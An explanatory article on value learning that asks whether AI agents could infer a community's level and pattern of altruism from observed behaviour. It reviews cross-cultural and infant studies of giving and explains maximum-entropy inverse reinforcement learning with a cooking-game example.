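# How AI systems could learn a community's altruism by observing its behaviour

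## The question and the terms it needs

Value learning is the area of AI research that tries to get machines to infer what people care about from evidence about them, so that designers don't have to specify it in advance. Altruism is a difficult case because communities differ in how much their members give up for others, for whom, and when. A machine that learns one community's habits may therefore suit another badly.

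Two cooks work in adjoining kitchens. The first has onions beside the stove. The second has to cross the room for each one, so makes fewer soups, and calls for help when passing the hatch between the kitchens. The first cook can put an onion on the hatch, but loses time doing so. A computer program receives a record of many people from one community playing the first cook, some of whom help often and some never. Later the program has a little money and is placed next to somebody poorer, and it must repeatedly decide whether to hand over a unit of it. Nobody has told it that generosity is good, or how much of it this community expects. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this setup in *Culturally-attuned AI*, using an online cooking game whose players identified as Latino or as White.

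Can the program learn what this community counts as proper giving? If it can, has it learned the values of everyone in the community, of the people who happened to play, or of an average person who may not exist? Experiments can settle much of the first question but much less of the second, partly because researchers use several of the key words in incompatible senses.

### What counts as altruism

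An act is altruistic if it benefits someone else and the actor gives something up by doing it, whatever the motive. *The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), a review of economic experiments, uses nearly this definition and contrasts it with a psychological one. *Altruism across disciplines* (Clavien and Chapuisat, 2013) distinguishes four senses, including a reproductive one, which concerns survival and offspring, and a behavioural one close to the definition above. It also gives a stricter version in which the giver must have no foreseeable way to get compensation, which would exclude a shopkeeper who hands out free samples. An experimenter can more or less guarantee that condition by making the encounter anonymous and unrepeated.

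Most philosophers define altruism by motive. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls the standard account, people act altruistically when they act on an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, meaning that they want it for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Suppose two cooks each pass six onions through the hatch. One wants the neighbour to do well and the other wants to look decent. Their records are identical, but only the first is an altruist on the standard account. The behavioural definition can also exclude acts that the standard account includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a man too ill to use his theatre ticket who phones the box office so that someone else can have it. His motive is purely altruistic, but he gives up nothing, so the act isn't altruistic under the behavioural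 definition.

Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, object that the behavioural definition departs from everyday usage, and they are probably right about everyday usage. The definition is still worth keeping because motives are very hard to identify. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had students watch a woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks (she was an actor on tape), and then asked whether they would take her place. Some could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more rounds. If people help only to stop their own discomfort, an easy exit should reduce helping. It did not do so among students whom the researchers had led to feel similar to Elaine, and so to empathise with her. But a defender of egoism can reply that leaving does not end the discomfort of someone who empathises, because they still remember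 what they saw. If experiments designed to identify motives leave that much room for argument, we cannot learn from a log of onion movements why anybody moved them.

Reciprocity is a response to what another person has done or may yet do. Biologists speak of "reciprocal altruists", who return favours only when they benefit in the long run. Fehr and Fischbacher contrast these with "strong reciprocators", who reward cooperation and punish cheating at their own expense, with nothing to gain. In one kind of experiment they review, a first player may send money to a second, who may then send some back, and the experimenter doubles every transfer. A selfish second player would return nothing, but more than half returned something, and they returned more when they had received more. Their behaviour is altruistic by the definition above, but conditional. A machine that had only watched these people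 return favours would have little evidence for predicting what they would give to a stranger who had done nothing for them.

Fairness is about how one person's share compares with another's. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Responders very often refuse offers below a quarter of the sum because they regard them as unfair, giving up money to make the proposer poorer. Fehr and Fischbacher still class the refusal as altruistic because it teaches the proposer to treat the next person better. In their experiment, proposers raised their next offer by 7% of the sum after a refusal. Calling this altruistic stretches the word, and it seems clearer to keep fairness separate from altruism.

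The kitchen case mixes altruism with fairness. The first cook has an unearned advantage, so passing an onion both helps the neighbour and narrows the gap between them. Oliveira and colleagues expect that what a program infers from such play may include some fairness as well as altruism. This could matter once money is at stake. An agent that had learned to prefer equal shares would stop giving when the two balances matched, whereas one that had learned to value the other's gain might continue.

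### Culture, and three things that people in a culture have

Brumann (2026), in *Culture*, writes that anthropologists use "culture" for all the socially shared components of thought, feeling and behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues stress that culture changes, because people reshape the values they take up. Here, "culture" means the values, norms and practices that members of a social group share, though they share them unevenly and these change over time. No member holds the whole set, and two people from the same street may disagree about how much to give a beggar, while the general pattern of giving on that street still differs from the pattern in another city. Any figure for a community's altruism therefore summarises people who differ.

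Values, preferences and norms are easy to confuse because all three can lead someone to give a neighbour a bowl of soup. A preference ranks one option above another. For example, a woman may like onion soup better than tomato without thinking that anyone else should agree. A value is a standard of what matters. If she believes that people with plenty should look after people with little, she applies that standard to soup and to money, and judges her own conduct by it when she falls short. A norm is a practice that people follow because others do and would think it wrong of them not to. In her village, whoever makes a large pot of soup sends a bowl next door, and she does the same for those reasons.

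The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a more exact version from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. People follow a norm when they prefer to conform only if they expect others to conform and expect others to think they ought to. On this account, a regular pattern of behaviour is not enough to make a norm. Nearly everybody brushes their teeth in the morning, for example, but they would do so even if their neighbours didn't.

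A norm can also exist where the behaviour has vanished. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik went hunting alone so that no one could claim a share of the catch. They avoided company because they were still bound to share with anyone present. An observer who counted only gifts of meat would have recorded none, and might well have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing.

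### How a machine represents a choice

The machinery for learning from conduct comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program improves its choices by means of numerical rewards. The program that chooses is the agent. At each moment it is in some situation (the technical literature says "state") and takes an action. A policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of situations and actions, such as this one of three steps:

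1. The cook stands empty-handed at the onion store while the neighbour calls for help, and picks up an onion.
2. The cook now has an onion in hand, and carries it to the hatch.
3. The cook stands at the hatch with the onion, and puts it down.

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and the theory assumes that the agent acts to maximize the total of these numbers over time. The numbers represent what the agent's choices aim at and need not correspond to feelings or payments.

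An example with invented figures shows how a reward function differs from a policy. Suppose the reward function gives the cook 1 for each onion put in the cook's own pot and 0.6 for each onion passed to the neighbour. A trip from the store to the pot and back takes four moves, and a trip to the hatch and back takes two. In twelve moves the cook can put three onions in the pot, for a total of 3, or pass six to the neighbour, for a total of 3.6, so the best policy is to keep passing onions. If the hatch is moved further away, so that the trip takes six moves, the cook can pass only two onions in twelve moves, for a total of 1.2. The best policy is then to cook, although the reward function is the same. A program that had copied the first policy would keep taking onions to the distant hatch, whereas one that had learned the two reward values could work out that it should now cook.

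In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers supply the reward function and the program searches for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The University of Washington illustrated the difference with tennis in its December 2025 announcement of the cooking-game study. Designers can reward a robot for each point it scores, or they can let it watch professionals and infer that the players are trying to score points.

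### Rules, stated judgements and observed conduct

Designers could write the values down as rules, which people can read, dispute and amend before the system acts. But "help a neighbour in need" doesn't specify how often to help or how much to give up, and communities differ on both. Rajesh Rao, the senior author of the cooking-game study, argues against coding one universal set of values into AI systems for this reason. His co-author Andrew Meltzoff, interviewed in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025), worries about systems whose training data come mostly from North America and Europe. Joseph gives the example of a teacher in Seattle and a teacher in East Asia who ask an AI how to get on better with their students and receive much the same advice, though the two cultures expect different things of a teacher.

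Another way is to ask people for their judgements and train the machine on the answers. The Moral Machine, an online experiment of the late 2010s, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. Delphi, a language model from 2021, learned from people's verdicts on short written descriptions of everyday conduct. Such questions can cover dilemmas that are too rare to learn about by watching people.

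But what people tell researchers may not match what they do. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, but that Chinese people were treated tolerantly in practice. People also misjudge their own communities. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A machine that learned the local norm from those estimates would have learned one stricter than any of the landlords' own answers. Some people even understate their altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on norms cites evidence that people who donate blood or return lost wallets often give a selfish reason, to seem normal.

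This leads to the third approach, which is to infer values from conduct. Oliveira and colleagues support it mainly by analogy with children, who absorb much of their community's values without formal instruction. As Meltzoff puts it, values are more "caught" than "taught". *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, by Kelly, Westra and Setman, gives the analogy some support by describing a human tendency, present from an early age, to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of the local community.

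Children show that a learner can acquire norms partly by watching, but this is weaker evidence about AI systems than it may seem. Children learn with whatever abilities they have, while a program has only those its designers provide. Children also ask why, get scolded, and find out who is cross with whom. The agents in the cooking-game study worked from recordings of other people's moves, which gave them much less to learn from.

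The more serious worry is that people's behaviour may not reflect their convictions. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* (Orui, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) lists reciprocity, conformity, reputation and the wish for approval among the things besides concern for others that can lead people to help. Similarly, a 1969 study of discrimination found that the main influence on whether people discriminated was what they believed society expected, ahead of what they personally thought right. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only their players' behaviour, not their beliefs or intentions.

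How far this could mislead an AI system depends on how much people's behaviour can change while their beliefs stay the same. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment that gives some idea. Players could help others at a cost to themselves, but only half of them could build a reputation by doing so. Those who couldn't helped in 37% of cases, and those who could helped in 74%. A program trained on the second group's behaviour would assign a much higher value to helping than one trained on the first group's, though nothing suggests that the two groups held different beliefs about generosity. The lower figure is not obviously the true one either, because where people care a good deal about being known as generous, their community may value that reputation too.

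## How altruism differs between communities and how children acquire it

If the chance to build a reputation can double how often people help, one community may look more generous than another only because researchers observed it in a different situation. To avoid this problem, economists have people in many places play the same game, usually for real money. In the ultimatum game, a responder can refuse the proposer's offer. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The games are usually anonymous and not repeated. Ultimatum offers are harder to interpret than dictators' gifts, because a proposer who offers half may be generous or may only fear refusal.

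### Variation between communities and within them

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The lowest average offer was 26% of the sum, among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon and whose families can mostly feed themselves. The highest was 58%, in Lamalera, an Indonesian village that lives by hunting whales, which requires large crews. Differences in how much people bought and sold in markets and how much they gained by working with people outside their families accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in average offers.

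That result comes from a fit to only 15 averages, and we can learn little about individuals from it. People's age, sex and wealth did not predict what they offered, and members of the same society made quite different offers. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15%, well below their average, so some proposers must have offered much more.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the Global Preferences Survey, which covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries. The survey scored altruism by asking how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros (or the local equivalent) they would donate. Only about 12% of the variation in scores was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country, though part of that must be noise, because two questions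 give only a crude measure of a person's generosity.

A 12% share means that people's altruism overlaps widely between countries. One country's average might be a standard deviation above the mean of all the countries' averages, and another's a standard deviation below it. If scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the less generous country would still be more generous than one picked at random from the other about three times in ten, by a rough calculation. An AI system given only a user's country would therefore have only a little information about that user's altruism.

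The survey also relies on what people say they would do, and societies, like individuals, may not act as they say. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* links several large cross-cultural datasets, including one from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Societies with stricter norms against free riding cooperated more, but those that put more value on unselfishness did not. Cooperation in such a game isn't quite altruism, but the result is a reason not to treat a ranking of countries by survey answers as a ranking by behaviour.

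### How much, to whom, when, and what it means

Communities can differ in how much people give up for someone else, and this is the difference that a single number represents best. The number is the altruism weight, written w, which is the value an agent puts on another's gain relative to an equal gain of its own. The agent then acts to maximize:

own gain + w × the other's gain

The cook in the earlier example, with rewards of 1 and 0.6, had a w of 0.6. An agent with that weight will give up one unit to give someone else two, because 0.6 × 2 is more than 1, but an agent with a w of 0.4 will not. If the members of one community will generally give up more to help others than the members of another, the first community has a higher average w.

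Even in the dictator game, w alone cannot explain what people give. The receiver gains one coin for each coin the giver loses, so an agent should keep everything if w is below 1 and give everything away if w is above 1. Yet many people give a third. To explain this, we have to add another assumption, such as that people like equal shares or that an extra coin matters less to someone who already has a lot of them.

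A single weight does much worse when generosity depends on who is receiving. In *Variations in limited resources allocation towards friends and strangers* (2022), Butovskaya, Rostovtseva and colleagues had 2,253 children and young people divide sweets between themselves and an imagined partner. The players came from seven ethnic groups, four in Tanzania and three in Russia, and played each game twice, once imagining a friend and once a stranger. In one game they could give the partner a sweet without giving up any of their own, and 91% did so for a friend and 60% for a stranger. Researchers call favouring one's own circle in this way moral parochialism.

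The Hadza, Iraqw, Meru and Haya in Tanzania treated friends and strangers more alike than the Russians and Tuvans did. Selfish choices towards strangers prevailed among the Russians and Tuvans, but both groups were much more altruistic towards friends, and Butovskaya and colleagues classed none of the ethnic Russians as selfish towards friends. Which groups are more altruistic therefore depends on who the recipient is. The partners were imaginary, and only one of the three games required participants to give something up to be generous, so the study is better evidence for the pattern than for the exact size of any difference.

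Suppose, with invented figures, that people in one town put a weight of 0.3 on everybody's gain, while those in another put 0.6 on a friend's and nothing on a stranger's. If half of the people they meet are friends, both towns have an average w of 0.3. A machine that had learned only this average would be right about the first town, but in the second it would put too little weight on friends and too much on strangers. It would need at least one weight for each kind of relationship, and the kinds themselves depend partly on the community. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study of children in the Congo Basin, points out that many people live in multi-ethnic communities where cooperation across ethnic lines may help everyone through shortages, so "outsider" may mean something different there than it does elsewhere.

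Communities also differ in when infants help. Vreden (2026) compared how infants in Uganda and the United Kingdom helped, and how their mothers encouraged them. Ugandan infants helped more without being asked, whereas British infants helped more when asked. An observer who counted only unprompted help would conclude that the Ugandan infants were more helpful, and one who counted only responses to requests would conclude the opposite. To account for this difference, a machine needs a record of whether the other person asked, so that it can learn a separate value for each case.

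*Being asked to help dampens the joy of doing good* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of children aged 6 to 11 in five countries. The children generally thought that people who help spontaneously are more willing than people who help on request, but the size of this difference varied with culture.

The local meaning of giving is the hardest of these differences to quantify. In Henrich and colleagues' study, the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half the money. Accepting a large gift there can put the receiver under an obligation to the giver, so an offer that seems kind in Pittsburgh may be unwelcome. Orma herders in Kenya likened a different game, in which everyone could pay into a common pot, to *harambee*, the village collections that pay for things like schools. Among the Maasai, describing a trust game with the local word for a gift relationship was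 enough to change how people played it.

People can also give for the sake of their standing. *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* reports more cooperation in societies where people believe that those around them prize honour, though thirteen societies are too few to establish that honour is responsible. Somebody could make a real sacrifice to help because refusing would be shameful, without giving the other person's gain any unusual weight. A w fitted to that person's behaviour may predict it well, but only in situations where honour is at stake.

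### What infants do

Some of these differences may begin before children can talk about them. Andrew Meltzoff helped run the infant experiments that inspired the cooking-game study. Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020), in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, tested 96 infants aged 19 months. An adult the infant had just met sat behind a low table and held up a piece of fruit. For half of the infants, he fumbled it onto a tray on the infant's side and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. For the other half, he tossed it there on purpose and did not reach for it. He never asked for the fruit back, and the infants could easily take it and go to the parent sitting behind them.

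In the first experiment, 14 of the 24 infants who saw the adult reaching gave him at least one piece of fruit, compared with 1 of the 24 who did not see him reaching. The fruit started in the adult's hand in both cases, so if the infants had merely been returning things to their owner, they should have done so in both.

Giving up fruit is a small sacrifice for a child who has just eaten, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 48 of the infants, whose parents brought them in just before their next meal or snack. These infants had last eaten 2.2 hours earlier on average, compared with 1.3 hours in the first experiment. They ate fruit in 24% of trials, up from 9%, which is decent evidence that they wanted it more. Of the 24 who saw the adult reaching, 9 still gave him some, and none of the other 24 did. Across both experiments, 10 of the 23 infants who gave in response to the reaching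 gave up every piece. The researchers did not measure any individual infant's hunger, and they acknowledge that waiting for a snack is very different from living through a famine.

Barragan and Meltzoff (2021), in *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others*, repeated the procedure with another 96 infants and added each child's favourite toy and bottle, which parents had secretly handed over. Of the 48 infants who saw the adult reaching, 19 gave him one or both. Many infants lunged or stretched out their arms when they first saw their toy or bottle in his hand. Of the 31 who did so in the reaching condition, 10 gave him the item they had been trying to get.

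The infants may have taken the reaching as an order. Barragan and Meltzoff concede this, but reply that complying with social norms is itself prosocial. That is a reasonable answer if we only want to know whether the infants behaved altruistically, but less satisfactory if we want to predict what they will do next. A child who obeys adults may keep the toy when another infant reaches for it, while a child who responds to need may hand it over.

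The researchers then pooled the data from both studies, covering 192 infants, and looked for factors associated with giving. Whether the adult reached for the object accounted for 20.81% of the variation in how often infants gave. Having siblings and having an Asian or Hispanic/Latino background together accounted for another 6.43%, leaving almost 73% unexplained. The share of trials in which infants gave was about 9 percentage points higher for those with siblings than for those without, and about 23 points higher for those with an Asian or Hispanic/Latino background than for other infants.

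Despite the 23-point gap, these backgrounds explain only a small share of the variation, partly because few of the infants had them, and a rare characteristic can't explain much of the variation across a whole group. Of the 96 infants tested in 2021, parents described six as Hispanic/Latino, three as Asian and nine as multiracial. The share is also smaller because half of the 192 infants never saw the adult reach, and those infants hardly ever gave anything, whatever their background. The gap itself is uncertain because the smaller group had so few infants. The standard error implies a range from about 10 to 36 points.

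Half of the pooled sample is the same 96 infants from the 2020 study, so the pooled result also does not independently confirm the first one. In the 2020 study alone, siblings and background added 10%, compared with 6.43% in the pooled sample, and the gap by background was 31 points. The lower pooled figures imply that the relationship was weaker among the newer infants, as often happens after a first finding.

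The 6.43% supports the modest claim that, among families willing to visit a university laboratory in Seattle, siblings and cultural background were associated with more giving. The researchers say it doesn't show that the parents' culture was the cause, and in the 2020 study they noted that they had no data on socioeconomic status, which could be confounded with cultural background. The figure would be almost useless for predicting what a particular infant will do. The analysis also put Asian and Hispanic/Latino infants in one category, so it can't provide a measure of Latino altruism for an AI system to use. The result was a reason to look for a difference among adults, which Oliveira and colleagues did in their 2025 game.

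### How children come to resemble the adults around them

Larger differences between communities seem to appear later. In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* (2026), Dorsa Amir and colleagues studied more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Amazonian Ecuador. The children played four games with sweets that tested fairness, trust, forgiveness and honesty, which often meant giving something up, according to Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development*. The researchers also asked people in each place what the right choice was, collecting judgements from more than 160 of the children's peers and nearly 90 adults in total, according to Boston College.

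The youngest children in all five societies mostly made choices that benefited themselves. From about age eight, their choices moved towards what their own community approved of. In some places, they became more likely to share sweets with someone anonymous or to refuse an unfair advantage. Shuar children concentrated on getting the most out of what was available and avoiding waste. Their choices matched the Shuar adults' answers, though a researcher who had measured only equal sharing might have called the children selfish. Amir commented that the children were following the norm rather than breaking it.

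Nearly half of the Seattle infants who saw an adult reaching for fruit gave him some, whereas five-year-olds keep their sweets. The same child could behave in both ways because the situations differ. The infants saw a person in front of them failing to reach something, while the older children were dividing resources with somebody they could not see.

An earlier comparison of six societies suggests that children's altruism also depends on whether they have to give something up. When they could benefit someone else without giving anything up, children did so more often as they got older, at similar rates in all six societies. When they did have to give something up, they became less generous as they approached middle childhood. The societies began to differ only at that age, as children moved towards the behaviour of the adults in their own society.

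None of this proves that children learn the local pattern from other people. If food is scarce, a Shuar child might see why to avoid waste without being taught. ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019) reports better evidence from eight societies. Researchers showed people two videos, one presenting the generous option in a dictator game as right and the other presenting the selfish option as right, and asked which was more correct. People gave more in communities where most favoured the generous video. Children's choices began to differ between societies at around age 8 to 10, about when children in all the societies were becoming more responsive to new norms.

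The best evidence that other people's behaviour affects how much children give comes from an experiment by Samek and colleagues in 12 countries, which Butovskaya and colleagues summarise. Children could share up to ten stickers with an anonymous child. The researchers told some of them that another child had shared one sticker, and others that another child had shared six. Those told about six stickers shared more overall. Circumstances at home can't explain the result, because the researchers assigned the stories at random, but the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

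Children may learn how much to share from the adults in their community more than from their parents. *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* describes a game in which 179 children aged 3 to 18, from a foraging people of the Philippines, decided what to do with five sweets. How much they shared varied a lot from camp to camp, and the only strong predictor was how much the adults in the camp shared on average. Children's generosity was not closely related to that of their own parents. They preferred to share with close relatives, especially siblings, but older children were more likely to include people less closely related to them.

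The Agta camps are evidence against assigning one level of altruism to each culture. The children all belonged to the same people, and an ethnic label would have hidden most of what could be learned from the adults in each camp. A machine may have to learn from a group much smaller than a nation or an ethnicity, and therefore from less data.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much children learn by watching. Barragan and Meltzoff speculate that infants learn altruism mainly by observation, since parents' values "leak out" in how they treat the child and other people. But Durham University's *How parents shape helpfulness in babies across cultures* (2026) reports that in the Ugandan and British study, infants whose mothers gave clear and direct instructions were more likely to help, both spontaneously and on request. This evidence is correlational, so it may be that helpful infants get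 more instructions. If instruction does matter, that is a further reason to doubt the analogy between children and a machine that only watches.

### What the communities have in common

Communities also resemble one another in some ways. *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a 2026 study that compared how children helped each other. According to a Russian news report by Кобзева, *Эксперимент с детьми из шести культур показал разницу во взаимопомощи*, the 336 children were aged four to nine and included Germans, Wichí from Argentina, Quechua from Bolivia and Kikuyu from Kenya. They took turns at a marble game in pairs, and one child in each pair had trouble with a jammed box or marbles scattered on the floor.

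Children in all six cultures helped about equally often, and helped most when their partner most needed it. They were quick to help with the jammed box but tended to leave the partner to pick up the marbles. Younger children simply did the job, while older ones more often explained how to do it. The cultures differed in how children helped. German children more often both did the task and explained it, and Kikuyu children were less inclined to take over the task. Henriette Zeidler, a co-author of the study, connects this with upbringing, since children in traditional rural communities are used to learning by quiet observation and children in Western countries are used to adults who explain everything.

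Adults in different cultures also respond similarly to small everyday requests. The British Psychological Society's *Helping hands follow similar patterns around the world* (2023) reports on researchers who recorded ordinary life in several cultures and counted small requests, such as asking somebody to pass something. People agreed about seven times as often as they refused, and they generally gave a reason when they refused. According to Technology Networks' *The Human Desire To Help Is Universal*, the places included towns in England, Italy, Poland and Russia, villages in Ecuador, Ghana and Laos, and Aboriginal communities in Australia. The researchers recorded people within their close social circles, so we can't infer from the recordings how anyone treats strangers.

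People in different societies also respond to others' conduct in some similar ways. Children and adults in all five societies Amir studied largely agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment* (2025) reports that children in communities from Canada to Vanuatu would give up something of their own to stop unfair sharing between two other children. Favouring friends over strangers was also widespread in the Tanzanian and Russian samples, though its strength varied.

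Researchers have mostly studied a small part of humanity, so behaviour common to all the societies studied may not be universal. A review of almost 2,700 studies, which the Max Planck Society summarises in *Who counts in childhood research?*, found that children from the Global North were vastly overrepresented. Still, communities fairly consistently look most alike when someone nearby visibly needs help that is easy to give, and differ more when people have to give up something of their own for someone they can't see. An AI system that had only watched neighbours pass things to each other could therefore learn a lot about human helpfulness but very little about how communities differ.

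## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

To learn how communities differ in altruism, a program needs records of people, such as the cooks in adjoining kitchens, who give something up to help. But these records contain only situations and actions. They don't label generosity or give a number for how much an onion on the hatch is worth to the cook who put it there. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to estimate those numbers.

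### Guessing a reward and correcting it

The program needs people's trajectories, a list of features (measured properties of a situation, such as whether there is an onion on the hatch) and a model of the environment, which specifies what each action leads to. It then goes through a loop:

1. It starts with a guess at the reward function, which can be random.
2. It works out the policy that this reward function implies, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
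3. It calculates how often an agent with that policy would be in each situation.
4. It compares these figures with how often the people were in each situation.
5. It raises the reward of situations that the people visited more often than the agent would, lowers the reward of those they visited less often, and goes back to step 2.

The loop ends when the agent's behaviour is close to the people's. Suppose the first guess rewards only onions in the cook's own pot. An agent with that reward would hardly ever go to the hatch, but the people in the record took one onion in five to it. The program therefore raises the reward for an onion on the hatch and works out a new policy, under which the agent goes there a little more often. Oliveira and colleagues followed these steps in the cooking-game study.

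Copying people's actions is simpler than IRL. A program can learn from the record to predict a player's next move in each situation. It doesn't need a model of the environment or have to solve the game repeatedly. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that copying would also have produced an agent for each group that reproduced the group's average behaviour. IRL has an advantage only if the kitchen changes, as in the earlier example where the hatch moved further away.

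Even then, IRL helps only if the program has found the right rewards. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and that some of them lead to different behaviour only in situations that nobody in the record reached. So a program that matches a community's behaviour perfectly in the kitchen could still act wrongly elsewhere.

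### From matching behaviour to a probability for each trajectory

The reason for comparing how often people and agents are in each situation is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose, with invented figures, that players put an average of two onions in their own pots and one on the hatch. If an onion in the pot is worth a to them and one on the hatch is worth b, their average reward is 2a + b. An agent with the same averages also gets 2a + b, whatever a and b are. Matching the counts therefore makes the agent do exactly as well as the players by their own standard, even while a and b are unknown.

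Matching the counts does not determine a unique reward function, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal. It does not determine a unique pattern of behaviour either, because many patterns produce the same counts. For example, an agent could always put two onions in the pot and one on the hatch, or it could alternate between putting all three in the pot and putting one in the pot and two on the hatch.

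Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed counts, the program picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the data do not supply. The resulting distribution has a simple form:

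P(trajectory) = exp(total reward of the trajectory) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory with one more unit of total reward than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, and one with two more units is about 7.4 times as likely. If a cook had only three possible trajectories, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 1, their probabilities would be about 58%, 21% and 21%.

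The formula implies that people usually do what serves them best but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This is convenient for data from real players, because if the program assumed that people always chose the best action, a single cook who wandered into a corner could make the whole record impossible to explain. Gleave and Toyer note that under the maximum-entropy model every trajectory has some probability, even if it isn't optimal under any reward function worth considering.

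The formula applies to whole trajectories, not to one step at a time. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes between two places. Two of the routes share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third, while a model that treats each junction as a separate choice gives half to the route that branches off at the start and a quarter to each of the others.

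But treating whole trajectories equally can lead to wrong inferences in the kitchen. Suppose there are two equally good ways to walk to the hatch and only one to the stove, and that a cook gains as much from either destination. The formula gives the hatch a probability of two thirds. Real cooks may well decide whether to help before they think about which way to walk, and so go to the hatch only half the time. The program would then record fewer visits to the hatch than the formula predicts, and infer that the cooks value helping less than they do.

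Another difficulty is that the 2008 method handles random outcomes only approximately, by assuming that they have a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that a program that maximises the entropy of everything that happens favours actions with uncertain results, because uncertain results add entropy. A later version counts only the entropy of the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows at the time. The two versions are equivalent when every action has a certain result, but a cook can't be sure what the neighbour will do next.

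### Observed visits minus expected visits

To find the best reward function, the program looks for the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. In each round it needs to know how the fit would change if it raised the reward of a given situation slightly. This is the gradient, and for the logarithm of the probability it comes out as a subtraction:

gradient for a situation = observed visits − expected visits

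Observed visits are how often the people were in the situation, and expected visits are how often they would be there if the current reward function were right. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient for each weight is the observed count of its feature minus the expected count.

The two terms come from the two parts of the probability formula. Raising the reward of standing at the hatch makes every trajectory that passes the hatch more probable relative to the rest. This raises the probability of the recorded trajectories in proportion to how often people were at the hatch. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so Z also grows, in proportion to how often the current model predicts people will be there, and this lowers the probability of the recorded trajectories. If people went to the hatch more often than the model predicts, the gain is bigger than the loss, and raising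 the reward improves the fit. If they went less often, lowering it does. When the observed and predicted frequencies are equal for every situation, no small change to the rewards can improve the fit.

Ziebart and colleagues note that when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the result of each action is certain, finding the weights is a convex problem. This means the program can't get stuck on an answer that is better than similar answers but worse than the best one.

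Calculating the expected visits takes the most computation. A cook with five possible moves at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion possible trajectories, so the program cannot list them all. Instead, it works backwards from the end of the game, adding up for each situation the exponentiated rewards of every trajectory that could follow. It uses these sums to calculate the probability of each action in each situation. It then works forwards from the starting position, calculating the probability of being in each situation at each step, and adds these probabilities across the steps to get the expected visits to each situation.

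Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on people. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route with 22 counts, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained the program on a fifth of the usable trips and had it predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, and in 53% of trips the match was at least 90%. Predicting the fastest route instead gave 72% and 43%. The model that treats each junction as a separate choice did nearly as well as their method, with 77% and 50%.

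This is decent evidence that inferred rewards can predict what real people do better than an obvious guess about their aims. It is weaker evidence that the program identified what the drivers cared about, because the test trips came from the same drivers in the same city. The program also fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the weights describe the group and may not describe any one driver.

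### Estimating an altruism weight

To estimate altruism this way, we can write the reward as own gain + w × the other's gain and have the program look for the w that best fits the record. Psychologists use the same expression. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* defines a person's "welfare tradeoff ratio" towards somebody else as the weight on the other's welfare. It treats the ratio as the combined result of several motives, including direct concern for the other person and an interest in norms and reputation. An altruism weight inferred from behaviour likewise reflects a combination of motives.

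Psychologists usually find the ratio by asking people what they would choose. In an example from *Why Motive Matters*, you make a series of choices between money for yourself and $10 for your friend, and the amount you could get rises from $5 to $10 to $15. Someone who gives up $5 so that the friend gets $10, but would take $10 for themselves instead, has a ratio between 0.5 and 1. This method assumes that people switch only once. IRL can use data from less consistent people, because it works from how often they choose each option.

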